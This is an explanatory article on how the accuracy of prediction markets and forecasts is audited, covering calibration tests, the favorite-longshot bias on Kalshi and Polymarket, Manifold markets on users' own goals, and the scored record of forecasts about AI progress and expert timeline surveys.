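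By contrast, Fine-Tributary's $44,000 gave people the chance to win thousands of dollars by betting against Mahan. A five-point push in a quiet market can last for months because traders gain little by correcting it, while a push to 96% soon attracts traders who want the profit.

The theory doesn't cover how long the correction takes. In the model, everybody submits orders at once and the price appears afterward, so nobody sees a distorted price during the correction. On TradeSports the correction took up to an hour, and in the Mahan market it came after newspapers had printed the distorted price.

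## Calibration audits of real platforms

The random bets on Manifold showed that an error of a few points can last for months, but not how large the errors in ordinary prices are. Researchers estimate the size of those errors with a calibration audit. They take resolved questions, group those that had similar prices at an earlier time, and compare each group's average price with the share of its events that happened.

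### How many questions an audit needs

Even when every price is right, the share of events that happen will differ from the price by chance. Among n independent events that each have a 30% chance, that share has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/n). For 100 events, this is 4.6 percentage points, so an observed share anywhere between 21% and 39% would be unsurprising.

Suppose events priced at 30% really happen 35% of the time. To detect this four times in five (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to count as significant, plus 0.84 to allow for bad luck. The required number of questions is therefore

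n = 2.8² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 660

An audit with the same precision in each of ten price groups needs more than 5,000 questions. Distinguishing a 5% chance from a 4% chance takes about 3,700 questions in the group that contains those prices.

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent questions, not the number of trades. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Trades on the same event share its outcome, and Le found that allowing for this made standard errors around 50 times larger than treating every trade as independent. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a factor of 50 means that 2,500 trades gave about as much information as one independent observation.

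### Choices that change the result

An audit's results depend on when it samples prices, because prices move toward 0% or 100% as the answer becomes clear. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 forum post, examines Manifold's yes/no markets at three points in time. Three days after opening, prices were on average about 8 percentage points higher than the share of events that happened. They were about 6 points too high halfway through a market's life and about 1 point too high three days before resolution. The last figure is of little use to someone who looks up a question months before it resolves.

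Part of the early gap may come from the audit's filters. The author dropped markets that lasted less than seven days or ended with fewer than three traders, which removed about a third of them. A commenter objected that nobody could have known either fact at the time of the forecast.

Such a filter can make accurate prices look miscalibrated. Suppose 100 markets ask whether something will happen by the end of the year, all are correctly priced at 40%, and 40 of the events happen. Ten happen in the first week, so those markets resolve early and drop out of the audit. Of the remaining 90 events, 30 happen, which is 33%, so the prices look seven points too high. These questions can resolve Yes at any time but can resolve No only at the deadline, so the filter removes mostly Yes outcomes. The author accepted the criticism but found the problem hard to fix because Manifold overwrites a market's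 planned closing time when it resolves early. The author decided to return the post to draft, so its figures are provisional.

Audits also differ in what they count. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* covers 588 million trades on Polymarket and calculates what buyers would have earned by holding their shares until resolution. For shares bought below 10 cents, the answer depends on the weighting:

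| What gets equal weight | Average return | How much more often the shares won than their price implied |
|---|---|---|
| Each market | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| Each dollar (for returns) or share (for errors) | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each event, with related markets grouped together | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

The average return and the average error can have opposite signs, as in the first row, because an error of a given size is a larger percentage of a lower price. The pooled loss of 19.3% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%.

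Grouping can change whether longshot buyers appear to profit. For example, an award has ten outsiders at 5 cents each, and the favorite wins. Ten unrelated events each have one longshot at 5 cents, and one of those longshots wins. If each market counts equally, buyers break even, because one of the 20 longshots wins. If each event counts equally, buyers lose everything on ten events and gain 1,900% on the other, for an average gain of 82%.

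An audit that counts both Yes and No shares can also miss a bias in the price of Yes. Suppose Yes is always five points too expensive, so Yes shares priced at 30 cents win 25% of the time and those priced at 70 cents win 65% of the time. In the 70-cent markets, No shares cost 30 cents and win 35% of the time. If there are equally many markets at each price, shares costing 30 cents win 30% of the time overall, and the audit detects no bias.

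Wide price groups can hide errors in the same way. Half the events in a group might be priced at 1% and happen 3% of the time, while the other half are priced at 9% and happen 7% of the time. The group's average price and the share of its events that happen are then both 5%.

### What calibration leaves out

Passing a calibration audit is weak evidence that prices contain information, as the earlier example of markets all priced at 20% showed. About 36% of Manifold's yes/no markets resolve Yes, so a site that showed 36% on every question would also pass, with a resolution of zero and a Brier score of 0.230.

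Le's results for Kalshi, weighted by the number of contracts traded, show how differently calibration and resolution can rank the same markets:

| Subject | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Finance | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Entertainment | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.160 |
| Weather | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Crypto | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.174 |
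| Sports | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.185 |

Political prices were by far the worst calibrated but had the best Brier score, because they separated events that happened from those that didn't much better than other prices. Sports prices had the worst Brier score, although they were almost perfectly calibrated.

Platforms have an interest in how people measure their accuracy. According to DL News, researchers used Brier scores and a logarithmic score to assess every political market on Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket from the last five weeks of the 2024 US election. Kalshi's side replied that accuracy should mean calibration.

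A skill score compares prices with a forecast that always states the base rate, the share b of all events that happened:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1−b))

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always forecasting the base rate. In the table, Kalshi's political markets score about 0.51 and its sports markets about 0.25. Comparing forecasts with the base rate is stricter than the common comparison with a Brier score of 0.25, which is the result of always answering 50%. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of 0.042 thirty days before resolution and calls it good because it is far below 0.25. But if only 4.4% of the events happened, answering 4.4% every time would also have scored 0.042.

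Scores from different platforms are comparable only when they cover the same questions. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares the two platforms on 64 shared questions, where the mean Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. The questions were not a random sample.

Another test is whether changes in the price predict the outcome. Suppose 100 questions are priced at 40% on Monday, and by Friday half have risen to 50% and half have fallen to 30%. If 25 of the events now at 50% happen and 15 of those at 30% do, the changes contained information, and the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.23. If 20 in each group happen, the changes were noise, and the score worsens to 0.25. In both cases the score changes by 0.01, the square of the ten-point price change. A flat base-rate forecast never changes, so it can't pass this test.

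### Favorites and longshots

The best-known calibration error in betting is the favorite-longshot bias, in which prices are too high for unlikely outcomes (longshots) and too low for likely ones (favorites). *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) recounts that Ali found it in more than 20,000 horse races. Page and Clemen examined 1,787 prediction markets on Intrade. According to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, they measured errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points more than 100 days before expiry but good calibration near the end. One reason for the early errors is that traders want compensation for tying up money for a long time.

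In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found the bias on Kalshi in markets that were about to close. They collected 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. For each contract they took the last traded price and, where available, the price at daily intervals up to ten days earlier. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 in total trading or a final spread above 20 cents, and markets open for less than a day. Like the Manifold filters, the trading and spread limits use information from the end of a market's life.

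Prices were good predictors overall and grew more accurate as the close approached. But the average contract that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of what its buyer paid, including fees, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The team tested the pattern by fitting a straight line to the profit on each Yes contract before fees. In cents,

average profit = −1.74 + 0.034 × price

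At 5 cents, the line gives a loss of 1.6 cents, so these events happened about 3.4% of the time. At 50 cents the error is almost zero, and at 95 cents the event happened about 96.5% of the time. The calibration error is thus under two points everywhere. This is consistent with losses of 60% because many contracts cost only a cent or two, and a 2-cent contract that wins 0.8% of the time loses 60% of its price on average.

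The pattern also depended on the type of question. For events with several mutually exclusive outcomes, such as who wins an Oscar, Yes prices in the fitted line are too high at every level, by 1.7 cents at a price of 5 cents and by 0.1 cents at 95 cents. Consistent with this, Zang and colleagues found that the displayed probabilities of such outcomes tend to add up to more than 100%.

On Polymarket, the favorite-longshot bias is clearest in crypto and politics, where bets on longshots lost money and bets on favorites made money, whether each market or each dollar had equal weight. The bias was absent in sports. In weather markets, bets on longshots lost 25% when each market had equal weight and gained 25% when each dollar did.

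### Fees, price steps, spreads and beliefs

The longshot bias could come from an exchange's rules or from its traders. The two explanations predict different things about who loses money and where.

During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged a fee of 0.07 × P × (1−P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. The total fee for each order was rounded up to the next cent. Only takers paid it, meaning traders who accept an offer posted by someone else, the maker. A hundred contracts at 5 cents cost $5 plus a 34-cent fee, which is 6.8% of the purchase price. At 50 cents, they cost $50 plus a $1.75 fee. *Kalshi's Favorite Lie* calculates that someone who pays this fee to bet on fair coin flips loses 3.4% on average.

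Fees therefore explain only about a tenth of a 60% loss, and the fitted line shows the bias before fees. Le estimated similar average fees per contract in politics (1.18 cents) and sports (1.33 cents), although the two are at opposite ends of the calibration ranking. Longshots on Polymarket also lost 5% or 21%, depending on the weighting, in markets with no reported fee.

Price steps, or ticks, matter more for very unlikely events. Kalshi prices are whole cents from 1 to 99. A contract on an event with a 0.2% chance can't trade below 1 cent, so people who buy at that price lose 80% of their money on average, even if everyone knows the true chance. A displayed 1% is therefore best read as "1% or less".

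This price floor is not the whole explanation, because it would make Yes and No shares at 1 cent do equally badly. Jonathan Becker, posting as jonbecker, summarized a study of 72.1 million Kalshi trades in which Yes shares bought at 1 cent lost 41% on average and No shares bought at 1 cent gained 23%. The Yes shares therefore paid out about 0.6% of the time, and the No shares about 1.2%. The difference suggests that some traders prefer to bet that something will happen. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, similarly found from 41.6 million Kalshi trades that traders systematically overbet Yes in markets that mostly resolve No.

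The spread between bids and asks is another possible cause. A taker who buys a longshot pays the ask, which may be 3 cents when the bid is 1. The audit then records a price of 3 cents, although the midpoint is 2. If spreads were the cause, makers would collect what takers lose, and makers who bought longshots through their own bids would profit most.

Bürgi and colleagues could compare makers with takers because Kalshi records which side of each trade was the maker. Takers lost 31.5% on the average contract and makers lost 9.6%, so takers paid for trading immediately. But the spread can't explain why makers also lost money on contracts that cost 10 cents or less. On Polymarket, buyers who posted their own offers lost money on longshots too, though less than buyers who accepted a seller's price.

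The Kalshi team then built a model in which traders choose between making and taking based on how far their beliefs are from the price. Beliefs vary around an average, and a parameter β moves that average from the true probability toward 50%. With β = 0, traders disagree but are right on average, and the model predicts that makers earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, which is the opposite of the pattern in the data. The model fits well only with β between 0.06 and 0.12. With β = 0.09, traders think on average that an event with a 5% chance has a 9% chance. So a modest shared error among traders, together with spreads and fees, is enough to produce the large losses.

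The model can't establish that traders misjudge small chances, because people who enjoy cheap tickets with large prizes would buy the same way without any false belief. It also treats Yes and No alike, which Becker's figures contradict. Bergring argues in a thesis that the bias is a premium caused by tick sizes and fees, not a behavioral failure. That explanation fits contracts near 1 cent, but it doesn't account for the losses of makers who paid no fee or the difference between Yes and No at the same price.

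Traders who knew about the bias could profit by selling longshots, but the reward was small. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. The median contract attracted only $8,982 in total, so a professional investor could not place much money there.

### Subject, horizon and trade size

One average for a whole platform can hide errors in opposite directions. Le divided Kalshi's trades into 216 groups by subject, time to resolution and trade size, and fitted a formula to each:

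log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

This is Platt scaling, the correction that Bridgewater's forecasting system applies to language models, fitted here to market prices. When a is near zero, b works like an extremizing factor. Prices are too close to 50% if b is above 1 and too extreme if it is below 1. The values of b for some of the time periods are:

| Subject | 3–6 hours before close | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | Over a month |
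|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

If a is zero, a political price of 70% a few days before the close corresponds to a real chance of about 83%, and a price of 10% corresponds to about 2%. A weather price of 70% a few hours before the close corresponds to a real chance of about 65%. Le suggests that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast.

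The political result held on Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45, and Le's Bayesian model, which allows for the large standard errors, confirmed it for Kalshi. But in that model about half of the variation in b between groups was noise, so any single cell of the table is weak evidence. The standard errors also treat different events as independent, although many of the political contracts concerned the 2024 elections, in which one national swing could decide dozens of contracts. Both exchanges covered those elections, so the bias toward 50% may be smaller in other years.

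Mixing groups can also produce a misleading average. Political trades one to three hours before the close combined contracts on the Electoral College, where b was 1.81, with contracts on the outgoing Biden administration, where b was slightly negative. For the combined group, b was 0.93, which looks almost calibrated.

In political markets on Kalshi, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so prices in large trades were further from the eventual outcomes. A calibration audit that weights trades by size therefore gives a worse result for politics than one that counts all trades equally. The gap remained when Le allowed for correlation between trades on the same event, though the plausible range was wide. A similar gap on Polymarket disappeared once Le allowed for correlation between trades in the same market. The data don't identify traders or their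 reasons, so the cause on Kalshi is unknown.

### Manifold and people's own goals

Most Manifold markets open at 50%, though only 36% resolve Yes. If traders have moved the prices only part of the way down after three days, the average price will be too high even if no trader is optimistic. The starting price, usually the platform's default, could therefore account for much of the 8-point gap in the Manifold audit. New Year's resolutions for 2024 also contributed, with 6,082 markets, of which 16% resolved Yes. The base rate would have been a much better forecast than the prices of these markets after three days, when their skill score was −0.28. The score had risen to 0.75 by three days before resolution.

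In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) separated the effect of the starting price from the effect of the traders. They compared 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, with 6,272 markets that other users created about outside events. About 95% of the personal markets and 90% of the others opened at the default of 50%, so the starting price could not explain a difference between the groups.

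The team first had to reconstruct the prices from order records. When they used only orders that were filled and never cancelled, their final price matched Manifold's in 91.9% of markets. Including all orders raised the match rate to 99.4%, because a cancelled order may already have bought some shares and moved the price.

Markets on people's own goals resolved Yes 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. Among goal markets whose final prices were between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 points. The difference between the two kinds of market did not exist when they opened but appeared within a day of trading, even when the person whose goal it was never traded.

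On the first day, human traders other than the creator lowered prices on outside events by 4.5 points on average, toward the rate at which such events happen. They lowered prices on people's goals by only 0.8 points. But they lowered prices by 6.4 points on outcomes the person would not want, such as relapsing or falling ill, and these markets did not end up overpriced. The same formula, currency and default applied throughout, so the difference must come from how people trade on these questions. Traders may share the person's hopes, or they may treat a stated plan as evidence that it will succeed, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

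Goal markets had a Brier score of 0.105, against 0.049 for outside events. Most of the difference came from their lower resolution (0.146 against 0.195), and little came from bias, since the calibration error was 0.004 against 0.001. A correction learned from markets before 2025 improved the final prices of later goal markets by only 1.5%, and the true effect could be zero. A formula applied to the price can remove a shared bias, but it adds no information about which people will meet their goals.

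To see whose trades contained that information, Chen and colleagues counted each price change as positive if it moved toward the eventual outcome and negative otherwise. Trading moved prices 27.8 points toward the outcome in goal markets and 37.3 points in the others. The person whose goal was being forecast supplied 38% of the movement in goal markets, about half of it on the last day, while creators supplied 9% in markets on outside events. Prices in goal markets therefore became informative partly because someone who knew the answer, and often controlled it, began to trade.

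### Do more money and more traders help?

Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) describes the optimists' view that theory and practice both show markets become more accurate with more bettors. The audits support this for very small markets, but the evidence is mixed for larger ones.

On Manifold, skill scores were close to zero in the markets with the least trading and rose with volume up to about 10,000 mana, with most of the gain in the first 1,000. Beyond 10,000, accuracy stopped improving or got worse. A commenter suggested that entertaining questions attract more trading and are harder to predict. The volume figures were totals at resolution, and news that settles a question can cause a burst of trading, so some of the volume may have been a result of the price becoming accurate rather than a cause.

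Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi contracts into five equal groups by trading volume. They estimated from fitted lines that a closing price of 5 cents was about 2.2 points too high in the group with the least trading and 1.5 points too high in the group with the most. The bias was clear in all five groups and nearly the same size in the three with the most trading.

The Polymarket study ranked markets only by their trading in earlier months, to avoid hindsight. Bets on longshots lost between 4% and 7% in the three less active quarters of markets and 29% in the most active quarter. A few events with heavy spending can dominate such figures, so they are poor evidence that trading makes prices worse, but they are also no evidence that heavy trading removes the longshot bias.

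Kalshi beat the poll-based models on the 2024 presidential race, but its thin markets on House districts did worse than the model from FiveThirtyEight, a polling analysis site. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi's 24 House contracts, which opened six days before the vote and drew less than $250,000 altogether, had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's model.

The accuracy of market prices may depend more on who trades than on how many people do. A working paper by Gómez-Cram and colleagues covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and about $13.8 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the paper attributes most price movement toward the right answer to roughly 3% of traders, who also tended to react first to news. In the City AM article *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the researchers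 calls this the wisdom of an informed minority, not of the crowd.

Accuracy may rise quickly with the first few traders and then level off because each newcomer to a tiny market adds a fair chance that somebody informed is present. Once informed people are trading, additional uninformed ones contribute little. This would also explain why volume helped less on questions whose answer only one person knew. In Manifold markets on people's goals with at least 15 traders besides the creator, prices were still 2.3 points more optimistic than in markets of that size on outside events. Experienced traders picked the winning side more often than others in markets on outside events, but had no detectable advantage in markets on people's goals.

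## Published probabilities on AI questions

Calibration audits of Kalshi and Polymarket draw on hundreds of thousands of contracts, but they don't necessarily isolate the ones about AI. Le sorts contracts into subjects such as politics, sports and weather, with no separate group for AI. Le's code and classification rules are public, so anyone could pick out the AI contracts and score them. The records on AI questions come mainly from Metaculus and expert panels, and they contain only dozens of resolved questions.

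### Why the record is thin

Many AI questions take years to resolve. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 172 questions on AI and other global risks. Of these, 38 had resolved, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

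Scoring only the resolved questions can also make forecasters look too slow. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by 2030, and 40% is the right probability for each. By the end of 2026, 20 of the events have happened, so those questions have resolved Yes. The other 80 stay open because they can't resolve No before the deadline. Anyone scoring the resolved questions then would find that forecasters gave 40% to 20 events that all happened, even though 40% was the right probability.

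Outcomes on AI questions also tend to be correlated, because one strong new model can raise scores on many tests at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that scores on the five benchmarks in one survey were quite correlated. If the errors on 64 questions have an average correlation of only 0.1, the formula used earlier for copies of a language model shows that they are equivalent to 64/(1 + 63 × 0.1), or about nine, independent questions. Detecting a five-point error in forecasts of 30% takes about 660 independent questions.

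People may disagree about what happened even after the deadline. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question never got an answer. Epoch AI first put the year's best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error.

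Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer the author decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous.

On Manifold, a question's creator can clarify the rule for resolving it while people are trading. One market, *Sudden jump in AI*, at first accepted evidence from a range of tests. In September 2025, the creator specified a single measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. The measure is the length of the longest tasks a model completes at least half the time. The creator also chose which scores would count as 30 minutes and which as two hours. Prices before and after that date are partly forecasts of different questions.

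### Forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. Panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

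The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and AI had more than seven months left to exceed the other two medians. The Planned Obsolescence author's January forecast of a related measure, task length at 50% success, also looked too conservative by early March.

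Forecasts with distant deadlines are harder to judge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If the question resolved Yes, this forecast would have a respectable squared error of 0.16 whether the event came in 2026 or 2039, so the score wouldn't show whether the experts had expected slower progress.

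The survey that Epoch AI analyzed is a cleaner test because every question had the same deadline, the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so as a group they were unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
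|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
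| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest miss was revenue, which they underestimated by almost half. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the gap.

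The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three events happened, so the Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions about one company's decisions can't show much about skill, though.

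In the 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters were much further off. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The question could resolve as soon as AI succeeded, and an early audit of such questions makes forecasters look as if they underestimated AI progress. But if 2.3% was the correct probability, the event had only about a one in 43 chance of happening.

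The same groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Since these groups did not underrate all technological change, it is harder to correct their AI forecasts with a general rule.

The median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but they were no more accurate than those of a program that extended the current trend.

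A good short-term record is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate significantly with people's estimates of existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The groups disagreed far more about the next decade than about the next year, and only the forecasts for the next year have been scored.

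### The older Metaculus record

Metaculus published the most detailed audit of AI questions in 2023. It scored 64 yes/no questions and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. For the number and date questions, it used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores of every question of the form "will the value be x or less?" Lower is better for both scores.

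| Forecast | 64 yes/no questions (Brier) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The skill weights and extremizing in the Metaculus Prediction improved the score on yes/no questions by 0.025, more than half of the Community Prediction's advantage over a coin flip. They made the score on numerical questions slightly worse. A Metaculus researcher explained that the crowd was already overconfident on the worst of these questions and that extremizing made it more overconfident.

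A Brier score of 0.25 is a lenient benchmark. If 29% of the 64 events happened, someone who answered 29% to every question would have scored 0.206, as good as the Community Prediction. Metaculus also simulated the outcomes assuming the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out sizeable errors.

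These older audits don't show that forecasters consistently underestimated AI progress. Prieto describes a July 2021 audit that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found forecasters too confident, with surprises in both directions. A reader who began adjusting Metaculus forecasts toward slower AI progress in 2021 would have made the later ones less accurate.

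### Money tied up for decades

Market prices on distant questions can stay wrong because traders would earn too little by correcting them. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2040, 14 years from now, but the market price is 20%. A No share costs 80 cents and pays 90 cents on average, a gain of 12.5%, or about 0.8% a year. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would turn the same 80 cents into $1.39, so they have no financial reason to correct the price.

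If money grows by a factor of G before the question resolves, a share that will pay q on average is worth q/G now. When the right probability is q, nobody gains by buying Yes at a price above q/G, or by buying No while the price of Yes is below 1 − (1−q)/G. Any price between these limits can persist. With q at 10% and a return of 4% a year elsewhere, the limits are:

| Time until the question resolves | Lowest price that can persist | Highest price that can persist |
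|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| 1 year | 9.6% | 13.5% |
| 5 years | 8.2% | 26.0% |
| 14 years | 5.8% | 48.0% |

The range is lopsided because the No buyer must lock up most of a dollar while the Yes buyer locks up a few cents. Shares in unlikely events can therefore cost far too much, and even a price of 48% would not attract a patient, well-informed seller. The calculation assumes that traders hold all shares until they pay out at the end. A trader who expects others to come to agree within a year may act sooner, but is then betting on other traders' opinions as well as the event.

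Manifold users can't earn bank interest on mana, so their alternative is to bet on other questions. A good trader can earn much more than 4% a year this way. If they expect 20% a year from short-dated markets, the 14-year range runs from 0.8% to 93%.

Platforms have tried to reduce this cost. In September 2025, Polymarket began paying 4% a year on long-term political and geopolitical positions. A yield equal to what traders can earn elsewhere narrows the range to the correct price. However, the offer did not extend to questions about AI as such.

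Manifold has lent users part of the mana in their open bets to use elsewhere. In the example, suppose the platform lends back 90% of the 80-cent stake without interest. The trader then ties up only 8 cents and has 18 cents on average after repaying the loan, whereas 8 cents invested elsewhere at 4% would grow to 14 cents. This makes correcting the price worthwhile, though an 80% loan would not quite be enough.

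Metaculus avoids the problem because forecasts there cost no money. But its users still have to wait until 2040 for a score, so they have little reason to keep their forecasts up to date.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Markets on human extinction have an additional flaw, because no one can collect on a winning Yes bet. In every future where traders are alive to spend the money, a Yes share is worth nothing and a No share pays 1. A trader who puts extinction at 40% therefore has the same financial reason to buy No as one who puts it at 0.1%, and their trades can't show which of them thinks extinction is more likely.

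If waiting cost nothing, traders who cared only about money would push the price of Yes to zero. But at 4% interest, a No share that pays $1 in 14 years is worth 58 cents today, so these traders wouldn't buy No while Yes costs less than 42 cents. They wouldn't buy Yes at all, so the price could stay at 1% or at 40%, whatever they believe.

The prices on such markets come from people who trade for reasons other than profit, such as expressing an opinion. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov lists several that he created on Manifold. The most active is about how AI would kill everyone if it did. Its leading answer was a gradual monopolization of resources, and an engineered pandemic was second. A commenter noted that traders can't benefit from a Yes resolution in many of these markets, and called them "mana-weighted polls." Another Manifold user opened a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity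 would resolve the applicable markets correctly.

Kendiukhov had also just created a market to predict which organization would be responsible for an AI that wiped out humanity. It had no trades yet, and he warned that its probabilities were meaningless.

Money has a different effect in markets where some traders care about the published probability itself. Manifold users have described a handful of long-term markets, often on extinction, in which a few very rich accounts hold the price where they want it, although this is almost certain to lose them mana. They meet little resistance because anyone betting against them would have to wait decades for a profit.

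A partial remedy is to ask about smaller disasters that leave the winning bettors alive. A series of markets on AI incidents with rising death tolls could show how quickly the risk falls as the toll grows. But the wording of these questions can also be unclear. When asked, the creator of one such series hadn't decided whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen.

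### How a survey turns into a year

Survey respondents stake nothing, so surveys avoid the problems of waiting for and collecting winnings, but they still need an aggregation rule. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040, but a few very late answers raised the mean to 2081.

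The most quoted survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimate in the 2022 survey was 2060. Each of the 1,714 respondents to this question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The published year was calculated from these answers in two further steps, so it need not be a year that any respondent named.

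*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how an analyst fits a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, two steps that both involve judgment.

The choice of curve matters most for years far from those the respondent was asked about. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. Three standard curves pass through both points exactly, but they disagree about when the probability reaches 90%:

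| Type of curve | Years until 90% |
|---|---|
| Weibull | 97 |
| Gamma (the type AI Impacts used) | 105 |
| Log-logistic | 160 |

The combining step can change the headline year even when nobody disputes the individual curves. Suppose five experts give a 50% chance within 5, 10, 20, 100 and 300 years, and that each expert's probability of success within t years is t/(t+m), where m is that expert's own 50% point. Counting from 2026, three reasonable summaries are:

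| Summary | Published year |
|---|---|
| Median of the five 50% points | 2046 |
| Year in which the average of the five curves reaches 50% | 2055 |
| Mean of the five 50% points | 2113 |

AI Impacts averages the curves, which makes its forecast a linear pool. Adamczewski prefers to show the median expert together with the range that covers the middle half of the experts, so that readers can see the disagreement. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post that shared Adamczewski's reanalysis, presents it as evidence that experts expect human-level AI later than people usually report. AI Impacts welcomed the reanalysis, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points readers to open code for trying other choices.

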